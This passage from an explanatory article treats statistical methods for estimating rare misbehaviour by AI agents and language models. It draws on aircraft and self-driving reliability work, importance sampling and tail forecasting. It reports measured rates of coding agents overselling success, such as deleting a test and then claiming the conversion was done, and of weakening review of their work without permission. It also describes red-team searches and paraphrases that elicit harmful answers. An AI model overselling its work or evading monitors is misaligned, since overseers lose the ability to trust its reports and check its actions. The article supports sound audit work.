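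The sequential test in that example takes 73 clean runs to rule out a 5% rate because it compares the 5% agent with a 1% agent rather than a perfect one. Each clean run therefore multiplies the evidence for the 5% rate by only 0.95/0.99. A test against a perfect agent would multiply it by 0.95 and finish after 59 clean runs, but it could never clear the agent after a bad run. The test against a 1% agent needs 14 more clean runs, but it can still clear the agent after a bad run, at run 113 or later. A 5% agent has a 4.8% chance of 59 clean runs, which is nearly all of the permitted 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. Its chance of 73 clean runs is only 2.4%, which leaves room for the risk of wrongly clearing it at a later point.

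### Measured rates

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Language models searched the records for two kinds of behavior. One was overselling success, as when an agent said it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the review of its work without the user's permission. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code into a live product.

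| Source of the sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| Public SWE-chat dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own work | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The difference between the two sources is far too large to be due to chance. If sessions are independent, the public rate of monitor evasion is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The 0.0% for Transluce's own work means at most one case, because two would round to 0.1%. If there was no case, the true rate there is below 0.08% by the rule of three, and if there was one, it is below 0.13%. The public rate is therefore at least ten times as high, though the figures don't show whether the users, the tasks or the models made the difference. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because each model accounts for a different, non-random part of the data.

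A controlled test avoids that problem by giving every agent the same tasks. Suppose five agents take such a test and cheat in 0.8%, 4.1%, 8.0%, 50.9% and 62.8% of runs.

The 181-run test would sort most of these agents correctly. One with a 0.8% rate passes 98% of the time, one with a 4.1% rate fails 87% of the time, and one with an 8% rate almost always fails. Ranking two agents against each other can take many more runs. The table gives approximate numbers for a 5% chance of each kind of error, if runs are independent:

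| Rates to tell apart | Runs needed for each agent |
|---|---|
| 0.8% and 62.8% | 10 |
| 50.9% and 62.8% | 370 |
| 0.8% and 4.1% | 470 |
| 4.1% and 8.0% | 800 |
| 1% and 2% | 3,200 |
| 1.8% and 1.9% | 390,000 |

An audit of one or two hundred runs can distinguish an agent that rarely cheats from one that often does, but it can't show whether an update has cut a 2% cheating rate in half. For much rarer behavior, a halving is impractical to detect, since telling 0.01% from 0.02% takes about 325,000 runs of each version.

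### What a tolerated rate means at scale

If an agent misbehaves in one run in 10,000, a million runs will contain about 100 bad ones. The 1% rate that the auditor tolerates in the running example would produce 10,000. A company could tolerate 10,000 misleading progress reports more easily than 100 deleted databases, so the tolerated rate has to depend on both the damage per bad run and the expected number of runs.

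Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the next million runs will contain fewer than one failure on average must first see about three million runs without a failure.

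Simulated releases have the same limit. OpenAI's simulations cannot measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a blog summary of the method. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a behavior just below that rate would occur nearly 5,000 times daily.

Scoring errors also matter more as the behavior gets rarer. If a verifier wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, an auditor who does 30,000 runs to rule out a 0.01% rate will get about 600 false flags. At half an hour each, checking them takes 300 hours.

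### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once every ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for a failure to about 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

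AI agents have an advantage here because an auditor can run many copies at once. The three million runs needed to rule out a one-in-a-million rate would take 10,000 copies under five days if each run lasted 22 minutes, and 25 years if each lasted a month. Butler and Finelli describe a similar exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They add that such systems usually take longer to process each input, which removes much of the benefit. They also assume a constant chance of failure. If the chance changes during a mission, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, which takes more testing.

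Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record is worth to someone with no other information. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, for example, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. By the same reasoning, an agent with 299 clean runs has about an even chance of another 299.

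Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even if a critical aircraft system met a requirement of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the formula behind the rule of three to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

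Measuring the death rate takes more driving than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock show that an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 events, however rare they are. At the human death rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. An auditor would need about 96,000 runs to measure a 0.1% bad-run rate with the same accuracy.

Common events take far fewer miles to measure. Police-reported crashes happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, so fewer than two million miles without one would be enough to show that a car crashes no more often than people do. Similarly, an audit can probably measure how often an agent oversells its work long before it can usefully estimate the risk of disaster.

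Rare faults remain hard to find even when developers fix each problem as it appears, because the common faults tend to show up first. In one military command system, Littlewood and Strigini found that testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires all tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. If a company retrains its agent after a bad run, the auditor can't simply add the old clean runs to the new ones.

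### Searching for the worst cases

An auditor can try to provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it. Red teamers write prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and software can search through thousands of variations. If the act is so serious that even one instance is unacceptable, a single success is enough to reach a judgment.

If an auditor tolerates a behavior at a low rate, they need to know how often it will occur, but a search can only show that it is possible. Suppose the search finds a strange 40-word request that makes the agent reveal a password. The auditor still doesn't know whether a user will send anything like it once a day or never. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mention this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and add that a search can also look in the wrong place and miss failures that users will run into. Auditors who choose their tests adaptively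 have the same difficulty estimating an overall rate.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common on purpose and then correct for it. They change a model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect answers from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer x the weight

p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer and q(x) is the same probability for the version used for sampling. The average, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original model gives a harmful answer. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

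Suppose the original model answers a question harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so once in ten. In 500 answers, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful ones. If each harmful answer has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimated rate for the original model is 50/1,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. An auditor who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

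In the experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling. A separate test shows why such rare answers matter. The researchers asked five models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token. Over 10,000 random attempts per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

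A precise estimate of how often a model responds harmfully to one prompt can be very misleading when another user words the same request differently. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully. One of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised the chance to 19%.

Outside auditors often can't use the method because it needs access to the model's weights. It also needs a judge that recognizes harmful answers, and an unsafe version of the model that misbehaves in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes leaks secrets but the unsafe version mostly gives dangerous instructions, the estimate will usually be too low.

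Weighting can become much less informative as runs get longer. Angell and colleagues tested single answers, and propose to handle longer exchanges by multiplying the weights of all the steps. If each step has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, then after 1,000 steps a few runs will have enormous weights and most will have almost none. About 21,000 of these runs would provide as much information as one run would if the weights were equal. The method could still work for long runs if the unsafe version differs from the original at only a few steps.

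### Reaching a rare event in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only a model's answers, not its weights. They divide a rare event into several less rare ones. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to random, mostly meaningless prompts. Of the first 1,000 answers, the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. The researchers varied those prompts, kept only variations that still produced at least 878 tokens, and found that the longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,719. The next stage reached 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of the four shares:

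0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.0335%

This took 3,700 answers. The same number of ordinary samples would have produced about one answer of that length, too few for a useful estimate.

Misbehavior would need a similar scale from mild to severe. An auditor might score how close an agent came to deleting a file without permission, for example, but if the agent goes from perfect conduct to deletion in one step, there is no intermediate behavior to score. The estimate also applies only to the chosen prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed how they generated the prompts, some results shifted by a factor of up to 100. They present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates to expect in real use.

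### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. They estimate the probability that each query in a test set will elicit a particular harmful behavior from the model. These probabilities vary greatly, and most of the risk comes from the few highest. The researchers then take the ten highest, convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), fit a line to the results, and extend the line to a larger number of queries.

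In practice, if p is the riskiest query's chance of producing the behavior, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

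The forecasts were good enough to be useful. When the researchers used 900 queries about dangerous substances to predict the highest risk among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

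To reduce computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This was only a rough substitute for harm, because a model can express the same instructions in many other ways. Angell and colleagues instead used their weighted estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased questions to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%, and the forecasts matched those risks well.

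Both forecasts depend on future queries resembling the test queries, which is doubtful when attackers adapt or users find new jobs for an agent. The largest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked was a thousandfold, and a real service may need a much larger one. Measuring each query's risk also takes many agent runs. Repeating each of 1,000 tasks 100 times takes 100,000 runs, which, if all are clean, is enough to rule out an overall rate of 0.003% without a forecast. The method therefore suits short exchanges far better than month-long work.

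### Combining tests with other evidence

An auditor who already has good reason to trust an agent needs fewer clean runs, but a convenient prior can produce a confident answer from almost no data. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits the self-driving problem with conservative Bayesian inference, in which the auditor states only a limited belief and the calculation uses the least favorable prior that fits it.

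Suppose an auditor wants to be 95% sure that an agent's bad-run rate is at most 0.1%, and is already 90% sure that it is at most 0.01%. The least favorable prior puts 90% probability at exactly 0.01% and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a bad agent is most likely to pass the test. Under this prior, 830 clean runs are enough, compared with 2,995 by the rule of three. If the auditor is only 50% sure beforehand, the number rises to 3,270, which is more than the rule of three requires, so a belief this weak doesn't shorten the test.

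The 90% has to come from somewhere. A developer might point to its earlier agents, all built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, someone with no other information should expect it to succeed next time with probability

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After five good agents in a row, the estimated chance that the next one is also good is 86%, and it takes eight to reach 90%. An agent counts as good here if at most 0.01% of its runs are bad, which takes about 30,000 clean runs per agent to show. The estimate applies only if the new agent is similar enough to the earlier ones.
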